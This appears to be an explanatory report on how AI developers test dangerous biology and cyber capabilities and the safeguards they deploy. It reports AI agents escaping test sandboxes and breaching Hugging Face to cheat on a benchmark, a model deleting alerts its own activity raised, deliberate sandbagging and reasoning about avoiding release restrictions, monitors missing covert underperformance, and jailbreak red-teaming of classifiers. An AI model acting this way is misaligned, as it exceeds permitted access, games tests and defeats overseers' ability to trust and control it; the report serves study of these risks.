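OpenAI said it did not have "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but it did not define that phrase. Its evidence was the model's high scores on written questions and the opinions of some experts who thought the model would help people. It had no demonstration that novices with the unrestricted model got meaningfully further than novices without it, which is what its definition of High describes.

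This wording is less informative than Anthropic's "cannot rule out". A developer could lack definitive evidence of danger whether its model is almost certainly harmless or almost certainly dangerous.

OpenAI acted anyway because, it wrote, its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and a series of improvements could carry a model across the threshold even if each looked minor. This is a good way to avoid overlooking gradual change, but it makes the treatment of o3 look somewhat arbitrary, because o3 had very similar scores and OpenAI had released it as a model below High.

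OpenAI used nearly identical language for GPT-5-Thinking in August 2025, but said its main reason this time was to be ready for later updates that might be more capable. SecureBio had found the model broadly similar to o3.

### What ten people per group can show

A hypothetical trial shows how little a small study can settle. Ten people plan a task with only the internet and average 30 points, while another ten who also have an AI model average 60. Individual scores in each group have a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer has said it will worry if the model triples people's scores.

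The measured ratio is 60 ÷ 30 = 2.0. Its uncertainty follows in four steps:

1. The standard error of each average is 20 ÷ √10, or about 6.3 points.
2. As a share of the averages, this is 6.3 ÷ 30 = 0.21 for the internet group and 6.3 ÷ 60 = 0.105 for the group with the model.
3. The two errors combine to √(0.21² + 0.105²), or about 0.24. This is the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm.
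4. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 0.46 on the logarithmic scale. That means dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 1.59.

The interval therefore runs from about 1.3 to 3.2. The developer can be fairly sure that the model helps, since the whole interval is above 1. But the developer cannot tell whether the model reaches the threshold of 3.

The number of people needed to settle the matter depends on how close the true ratio is to the threshold. For an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below 3, the trial would need roughly these numbers:

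| True ratio | People per group |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | 27 |
| 2.5 | 120 |
| 2.8 | More than 800 |

A developer could recruit 27 people per group without much trouble, but is unlikely to find 800 who will each spend two days on the task for every new model. Trials are least able to classify models near the threshold, where the answer matters most.

In Anthropic's trial, participants scored 25% ± 13% without Opus 4 and 63% ± 13% with it, a ratio of 2.53. If the ± is a standard deviation, then with nine people per group the same method gives an interval of about 1.7 to 3.7 around that ratio. If it is a 95% margin, the interval is about 1.4 to 4.4. Both intervals include the threshold of 2.8, so Anthropic was right not to treat a ratio just below it as a pass.

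The meaning of the ± matters more for Sonnet 4. The upper end of its interval is about 2.5 if the ± is a standard deviation and about 3.0 if it is a 95% margin of error. If it is a margin of error, the trial alone would not have cleared Sonnet 4 either.

Small trials are better at detecting whether a model helps than at measuring how much. In another study, Anthropic divided 24 novices into three groups of eight and had them plan how to acquire a virus. Those using a model without safeguards did significantly better than those with only internet search. Eight people per group were enough to detect a difference, but whether a model crosses the threshold depends on how large the difference is.

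### Why the other evidence doesn't fill the gap

More participants would narrow the interval, but someone would still have to choose a number to compare it with, because words like "significantly" and "meaningful" don't specify one. Anthropic chose numbers, but it derived them for a real-world trial and applied them to a written one. It admits it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and it relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. So people could agree on every score in this section and still disagree about whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

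Written trials also leave out most of the practical barriers. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and struggle to put it into words. Ho and Berg note that written trials miss the physical part of this skill and barely address how someone would get access to a well-equipped laboratory without attracting attention.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an early attempt to test this in a laboratory. In 2024, eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude, which left little room for Claude to help. The result was not reassuring, because it hinted that tacit skill might be less of a barrier than many had supposed.

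Another weakness is that models have quickly become too capable for most public sets of automated questions. By Ho and Berg's count, automated sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic called the virology troubleshooting test "saturated" because its models had passed the expert average of 22.1%. Ho and Berg think this was a mistake, since the best score at the time was only 43.8%. They are right that the test can still measure progress, but it can no longer rule out dangerous capability by showing that a model scores below experts. Even Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic considered safe at ASL-2, had scored above them.

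Refusals can distort scores in the other direction, making a model look less capable than it is. With its safeguards in place, GPT-5-Thinking refused every prompt in SecureBio's longer tests, so the evaluators had to rely on a helpful-only version to measure its abilities. That usually solves the problem, but in one of the virology tasks the finished Claude models did better than their helpful-only counterparts, so removing refusals does not guarantee that testers see a model at its best.

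Product changes can also interfere with testing. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed and began to answer after a few seconds of reasoning instead of working through long chains of searches. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. The evaluators noticed the problem, but they might have mistaken a less obvious fault for a lack of ability.

A large laboratory trial with an unrestricted model would resolve more of these doubts than anything else, but it takes too long to guide a release. Anthropic released Opus 4 about three months after Sonnet 3.7. The laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions. It tested models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026. Even without laboratory work, one group of ten novices in *LLM Novice Uplift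 on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) took two months to work through the written questions.

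## Cyberattacks: why GPT-5.3-Codex was released and Astra was held back

Developers can test hacking more directly than bioweapons work, because they can install software that companies actually use on an isolated computer and tell the model to break in. Even so, OpenAI could not say whether its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High in cybersecurity. It released the model straight away, in February 2026, with extra safeguards. Six months later it could not say whether Astra had reached Critical, and this time it delayed the release and stopped part of its own internal work.

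### Three tests for three skills

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model belonged there. It relied on canary thresholds, and its reasoning ran as follows:

1. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm by either of the routes in its definition of High, which are automating whole operations and automating the discovery and use of valuable flaws.
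2. In every incident the attackers had needed three skills. They had to find advanced flaws worth exploiting, carry an attack through from start to finish, and work consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid notice.
3. OpenAI chose one test for each skill and set a threshold on each.
4. If a model misses any of the thresholds, it lacks a skill that every such attack has required, and OpenAI can rule out High. If it meets all three, it may or may not be High.

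OpenAI says that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Every earlier model had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer use the tests to rule High out, although passing them did not establish that the model had reached it.

| Skill | Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | Limits that OpenAI acknowledges |
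|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Professional-level "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a flawed program to retrieve a hidden piece of text | About the same | About the same | Scripted routes and isolated skills, with no need to plan or run a campaign |
| Consistency | CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications | 90% | 87% | Covers only web applications, while flaws in operating systems matter more |
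| Attacks from start to finish | Cyber Range, a set of multi-step operations in simulated networks | 80% | 53% | No defenders who might notice and interrupt, and less clutter than a real network |

The CVE-Bench result is weak evidence for changing the classification. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each, or 102 runs, so a gap of three percentage points is about three runs. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. If OpenAI based that judgment on CVE-Bench, the threshold lay between 87% and 90%, and chance alone could have put the two models on opposite sides of it.

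The Cyber Range scores rose more, from 8 of the 15 scenarios solved by GPT-5.2-Codex to 12 by GPT-5.3-Codex. One scenario required the model to realise that a server was running altered software, find a copy of that software and work out how to attack it. GPT-5.3-Codex did this unaided, whereas earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them key details. In two other scenarios it exploited unintended weaknesses in the test set-up, in one case to delete alerts that its own activity had raised. After OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, the model solved one of these two scenarios as intended and failed the other.

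But four of the 15 scenarios were new, and they account for much of the gap. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 10 of the 11 older ones, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released before GPT-5.2-Codex, had solved 9. The scoring is also generous. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 tries, so a model that succeeds one time in twenty has a 56% chance of passing (1 − 0.95¹⁶). Generous scoring suits a canary threshold, which is meant to avoid missing a dangerous ability, but a pass reveals little about how reliably the model can carry out an attack.

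### An outside test with a different answer

Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, also tested GPT-5.3-Codex before its release. Its CyScenarioBench consists of long attack scenarios in which a model has to plan, make choices and recover when something goes wrong. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of them. It often spotted a plausible way in, but it could not keep its reasoning coherent over several stages or adapt when an early assumption proved false.

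The model did better on short, well-defined tasks. It succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks, 72% at finding and exploiting flaws and 53% at evading detection. GPT-5.2, an older model that OpenAI had placed below High, scored 100%, 80% and 53% on the same three groups of tasks. Irregular judged the two models "materially similar", though the comparison is rough because Irregular ran the older model with different supporting software.

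OpenAI and Irregular therefore disagreed about the skill that matters most for large attacks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex "sustains coherent progress through multi-step operations", and Irregular found that it consistently did not. Both could be right about their own scenarios, which may differ in difficulty. But the classification depended on which test OpenAI used. If OpenAI had used CyScenarioBench to test end-to-end attacks, the model would have failed, and by the logic of canary thresholds OpenAI could have ruled out High.

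On this evidence, GPT-5.3-Codex was probably below High. Irregular fairly described its High rating as "a conservative deployment posture" that canary thresholds can trigger.

Canary thresholds are also reliable only if a low score means low ability. This weakness didn't affect this case but could affect later ones. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex and reported that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology or chemistry. Apollo also documented cases in which the model reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its own release. A model that deliberately underperformed on a canary test could be cleared despite having the ability the test was meant to detect.

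### The Hugging Face breach

By July 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model that it also rated High. Outsiders came to suspect that this rating was too low, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex may not have been capable enough to be rated High.

That month OpenAI was running hacking tests on several models with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents, copies of a model that each work on a task, escaped their isolated test environments and reached the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

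No human had told them to do this. They were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised were among those 198.

An unreleased research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of the damage. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the exploits and copied some private test data to a public page. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) counted at least three previously unknown security flaws that the agents used.

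OpenAI was slow to notice. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot".

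#### Had the models already reached Critical?

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several AI policy experts thought the breach met OpenAI's definition of Critical. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said "a plain reading" of the definition pointed that way. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said it looked "awfully like" the internal model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

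OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and said it was reviewing the incident. The answer mattered because a Critical rating would have triggered the promised halt to development.

The first route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and Johnson conceded that this wording left room for dispute. He was unsure whether the flaws in the breach covered "all severity levels", since a stricter reader might require the model to take control of the core of an operating system. The other terms are just as vague. The agents attacked the systems of a few companies, which may or may not count as "many", and nobody had defined how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". Someone could therefore deny that the models had reached Critical without disputing any of the facts.

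The breach also showed how tests can understate what models can do. The agents shared their discoveries and divided up the work over several days, and OpenAI believes this let them achieve far more than any one agent could have alone. A developer who tests agents one at a time, or stops them after a few hours, will miss this, so a low score on such a test is only weak evidence that the models lack a capability.

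Epoch AI argued that expert assessments and existing benchmarks had already given good reason to expect that models could carry out such an attack, and that it was surprising only that they chose to do so.

Later tests, described below, suggest that OpenAI was right to keep GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, but they don't show whether the research model reached that level. OpenAI (2026) said on 28 July that it had never intended to release the research model and had since deactivated and encrypted it. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, so the one that broke into Hugging Face was never placed at that level.

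### OpenAI slows Astra down

Astra had no part in the breach, but OpenAI was preparing it for release at the time. In early August, a few days of internal tests showed large gains in coding and hacking. OpenAI concluded from those results and expert opinion on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical. It announced this the next day, while it was still testing.

OpenAI moved its work on Astra into more isolated environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. Internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements had to stop until it did.

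This was one of several overlapping delays, and the finding about Astra did not cause all of them:

| What OpenAI held back | Reason | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Certain training of its most advanced models, including some for Astra | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks later, when smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of the new security requirements | OpenAI could not rule out Critical | The work met the requirements |
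| Larger training runs for future versions of Astra | OpenAI wanted a safer and more secure training environment | 28 August, when it restarted the large run it had paused |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | OpenAI had not yet cleared them | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Public release of Astra | OpenAI was strengthening and testing its protections | 3 September |

The larger runs used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI had traced part of the Hugging Face breach to this kind of training, which had rewarded agents for increasingly elaborate cheating.

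Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that OpenAI could be the first leading developer to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about the delay. In February, by contrast, Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

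### What settled the question

On 1 September, less than four weeks after its first announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical. This answer was clearer than any from the biology evaluations in the previous section because OpenAI could ask Astra to attempt almost exactly what the definition of Critical describes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI's security experts tested the model. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the rest of the machine. They told it to find unknown flaws and use them to take over each target. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work.

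After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

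This evidence is much stronger than the canary tests on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had by then retired CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag puzzles because recent models were scoring close to the maximum. Some of the newer automated tests also have problems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model turns known browser flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thinks it may have remembered some of the flaws from its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

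The gap between the two models is wide on most of the other tests:

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular): attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular): long scenarios solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| SRE-Bench: working out how a program functions without its source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
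| Evading detection (Irregular), average success | 52% | 51% |

GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none of Irregular's long scenarios in February, but Astra had completed nearly all of them by September. On these tasks, an attacker with Astra could break into more systems than one with GPT-5.3-Codex but was little better at staying hidden.

#### Was Astra clearly over the line?

Irregular's findings complicate the classification a little. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser and a mobile phone, and concludes that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, and it solved none of the challenges in the "Elite" category.

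OpenAI's definition requires success against "many hardened" systems, and OpenAI reports that Astra broke two. Its results may differ from Irregular's because OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of helper agents, while Irregular kept it off the public internet. Someone contesting the rating could still have argued, as in July, that two systems aren't many. OpenAI was right to read its wording strictly this time, because a model that can defeat a current browser and operating system in two days can probably defeat other targets too.

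Evidence that a model has crossed a threshold is also harder to fake than evidence that it has not, because a model can underperform on purpose but can't fake a working attack. This matters more with Astra than with earlier models. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert underperformance by Astra. Astra underperformed only on instruction, but a low score may be weaker evidence that its successors lack a dangerous ability.

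#### The test by the UK's AI Security Institute

Independent support for the rating came three months after release. The UK government's AI Security Institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both Astra models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

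| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, its November successor | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the institute thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer.

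OpenAI's own test showed that Astra could break individual pieces of well-defended software, and the institute's test showed that it could carry out a whole attack on a well-defended network. But the conditions of the institute's test favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards, so the result reflects the model's capability rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it.

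### Why the same finding had different effects

OpenAI said "We cannot rule it out" about both models, but it released GPT-5.3-Codex immediately in February and slowed down Astra in August. The main reason is that OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model it expects to reach Critical, but requires misuse safeguards for High only at release. OpenAI can therefore leave a question about High unresolved until launch day, whereas a question about Critical affects work already going on inside the company.

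The thresholds also address different dangers. OpenAI designed its February safeguards mainly to obstruct people who might use GPT-5.3-Codex for attacks, and such people can do little before a release. For Astra, it had to guard against the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. A model can do that during training, where the filters on OpenAI's products offer no protection. The Hugging Face breach had just shown that such actions could happen in OpenAI's own test environment.

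The remaining difference was whether the safeguards were ready. OpenAI had spent months preparing its High safeguards for cybersecurity before it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, so it could apply them immediately, though critics disputed whether they were complete. It had no equivalent set for Critical. In August it was still building the isolation, monitoring and access controls it needed, and repairing the weaknesses the breach had exposed.

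If those protections had already existed, the finding would probably have caused little delay. The slowdown was modest anyway. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical, and it never stopped all work on the model. It restarted its large training run four days before declaring that Astra had crossed the threshold.

#### A release with the hacking abilities held back

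Although Astra had reached Critical, OpenAI's framework allowed its public release once the company judged that its safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. OpenAI published the system card and released the model on 3 September.

The version most people received was much less useful for hacking than the model OpenAI had tested. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes it as limited to defensive tasks, such as checking code for security problems. A small group of testers got access to the advanced abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to vetted security professionals through its Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4% of requests for code showing that a flaw can be exploited, compared with 92% for the version with Daybreak Blue access.

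This arrangement can hinder defenders, who often need to attack a system to learn whether a flaw is serious. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI accepted that the limits would block some legitimate security work. OpenAI also warned that its monitoring might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

### Claude Mythos Preview: release to selected organisations

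In April 2026, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, rather than releasing it to the public with safeguards or keeping it in-house until better ones were ready. The organisations used the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Mythos Preview's abilities explain the caution. The AI Security Institute found that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

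A developer that chooses who can use a model has less need to know exactly how dangerous it is. If the model is open to everyone, the developer has to rely on filters to stop attackers, and must judge whether they are strong enough for the model's true abilities. If the developer vets each organisation, far fewer attackers get access. But vetting does not stop a model from misbehaving during development, which was half of OpenAI's problem with Astra, or remove the risk that someone steals the weights.

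Holding a model back also keeps a capability scarce only until rivals have it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not confined to one model family. Anthropic itself released a safer version of Mythos in June. Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

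## The safeguards switched on and the evidence that they hold

Safeguards matter much less when a developer can show that a model is below a capability threshold, because someone who got past every filter would still get little dangerous help. The developers could not show this for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex, so the case for releasing those models depends on whether the safeguards would stop people from misusing any dangerous abilities the models have.

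Safeguards are in some ways easier to test than capabilities. Red-teamers can attack the actual product, and they can usually tell when they have succeeded. But if they fail, that shows only that they found no way through in the time they had.

### What ASL-3 is meant to stop

Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 measures to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interpreted this to mean that the company must identify the most likely ways that AI could help individuals obtain and use CBRN weapons, and put significant obstacles in their way. The company set no numerical target because it thought nobody could base an estimate of the risk on real-world statistics. It also rejected stricter readings that would require it to block every conceivable route or stop every attack.

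Anthropic chose its safeguards based on what an attacker would need. After consulting biosecurity specialists, it concluded that a non-expert would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. To get them, the attacker would need a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's abilities mostly intact. When Anthropic first wrote the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. Anthropic wanted to make such jailbreaks rare, hard to develop and short-lived.

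The measures have a narrow aim. Anthropic did not design them to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to address dangers unrelated to CBRN weapons. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic was still considering whether to extend them to the other kinds of weapons in CBRN-3. Anthropic also offered less assurance that the measures would stop an attacker who needs only a little help.

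### How Anthropic builds the classifiers and backs them up

The main obstacle is a set of classifier guards called Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain how Anthropic makes them:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and permitted content. In an example about chemistry, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone purify restricted chemicals.
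2. A language model without refusal training writes sample requests and answers for each category.
3. The researchers multiply these samples by translating them, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques.
4. They train classifiers on the samples, along with a large pool of harmless conversations. One classifier checks what the user sends. Another scores the model's answer as it appears and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

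To cover a new threat, Anthropic can rewrite the list and train the classifiers again. It expects people to get past them occasionally, so it added further measures:

- **Offline monitoring.** More powerful classifiers examine conversations afterwards. They can be more accurate because no user is waiting for a reply, but they cannot take back an answer.
- **Bug bounty.** Anthropic pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. If a skilled person needs 50 hours to find one, the top reward comes to $520 an hour.
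- **Threat intelligence.** Contractors search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- **Rapid response.** A language model writes variations on a newly discovered jailbreak, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on them. It can often do this within ten days, but a more fundamental weakness could take months to fix.
- **Exemptions.** Anthropic turns off some of the blocking for organisations it has vetted, and continues to monitor their use.

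Anthropic tested rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming. It trained a new classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Producing the classifier took less than an hour. The method therefore works well against attacks that resemble known ones, but Anthropic expects some future attacks to need a different defence.

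### The first red-teaming results

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of the classifiers, and about 183 actively participated. They were offered up to $15,000 for finding a single strategy that would get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the most successful participant answered six questions across all of their reports combined.

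Safety training alone provided much less protection. On a sample of prompts from the red-teaming, 16% of attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. With both classifiers added, 0.5% succeeded.

However, this early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. The researchers then built a more practical version to block chemical-weapons content and tested it with automated attacks. The classifiers reduced the attacks' success rate from 86% to less than 5%. They refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

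The study's best-known results therefore come from two different systems. People spent thousands of hours attacking one that Anthropic could not sell, but the sellable version had faced only automated attacks.

HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in a public challenge to jailbreak a later version, and four teams got through all eight levels. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a "borderline-universal" one, and the other two combined several separate jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, the successful participants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

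Fifty hours is not long for someone prepared to spend months on a weapon. But the participants had an advantage a real novice would lack, because an automated grader told them when an answer was good enough. Most attackers wouldn't need to find their own jailbreak if someone else published one, so the protection depends heavily on how quickly Anthropic finds and fixes published jailbreaks.

#### Does a jailbroken model still help?

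A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers can still make the model less useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another.

Anthropic tested the safeguards' practical effect in the 24-person virus-planning trial described earlier. One group had internet search, another had an unguarded model, and a third group of eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The third group did no better than the internet group, despite having an extra day because of technical problems, and did significantly worse than the unguarded-model group.

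This trial is the most direct evidence that the safeguards reduce uplift, but it tested only one jailbreak. Its groups of eight people could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit over internet search. Anthropic warned against assuming that every jailbreak would weaken the model this much.

#### The classifiers on Opus 4

The classifiers that Anthropic planned to release with Opus 4 were smaller than those in the public challenge and designed to refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that this could make them easier to defeat. In automated tests, they blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 variations on 25 harmful biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of jailbreaks that red-teamers had used to get harmful answers, compared with 93.1% for the early version that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks.

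These tests used known techniques, so they are weak evidence about new ones. Anthropic's bug bounty and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks before launch. Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them.

### Later classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues compared four generations of classifiers. Their red-teamers tried to get answers to eight CBRN questions. The researchers counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

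| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary queries refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that judges the request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| A small classifier that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | None | 0.036% | 27.8 |
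| A probe of the model's internal activity that passes suspicious cases to a classifier | 1 | 198,000 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first system protected Sonnet 3.7, the same model the ASL-3 classifiers protected in the bug bounty before Opus 4 launched, so it was probably close to the safeguards Opus 4 had at release. The four universal jailbreaks found against it took an average of 27 hours each to find.

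The newest system saves a lot of computation by running a very lightweight check on all traffic and sending only about 5.5% of it to a more computationally intensive classifier. Anthropic built the system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and measured its refusals on a month of real traffic.

The improvement in security is less certain. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one high-risk vulnerability. If it were no stronger than the oldest system, they would have expected to find about 3.7 in 198,000 attempts. Even then, assuming the attempts were independent, they would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The newest system is probably stronger, but one discovery is too few to show by how much.

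A bug bounty can also miss what better-equipped attackers find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts outside the bounty later found one, using automated tools and considerable effort.

#### Fable 5

Anthropic relied on similar classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak. Researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the cybersecurity safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

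Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models because Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It later found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and it considered the jailbreak minor. It trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

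The dispute was partly about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no agreed way to measure that. Anthropic has since drafted a five-level scale with several partners. A jailbreak's level depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it.

### Protecting the weights

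None of these classifiers would help if someone stole the model's weights. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic added more than 100 controls to those it already had. Several of them make it harder for one compromised person or computer to expose the weights:

- An employee who wants access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically.
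- Company computers run only approved software.
- Some changes to important code need additional reviews, and programmers must sign their changes cryptographically.

Anthropic considers its limits on outbound data more experimental. Weights are very large files, so limiting transfer speed gives the company more time to notice a theft. Copying one terabyte of weights would take under three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and said it expected to eventually make them low enough that an undetected theft would be very difficult.

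About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks, at the low end of the 5–10% it had planned. It still had work to do, including reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

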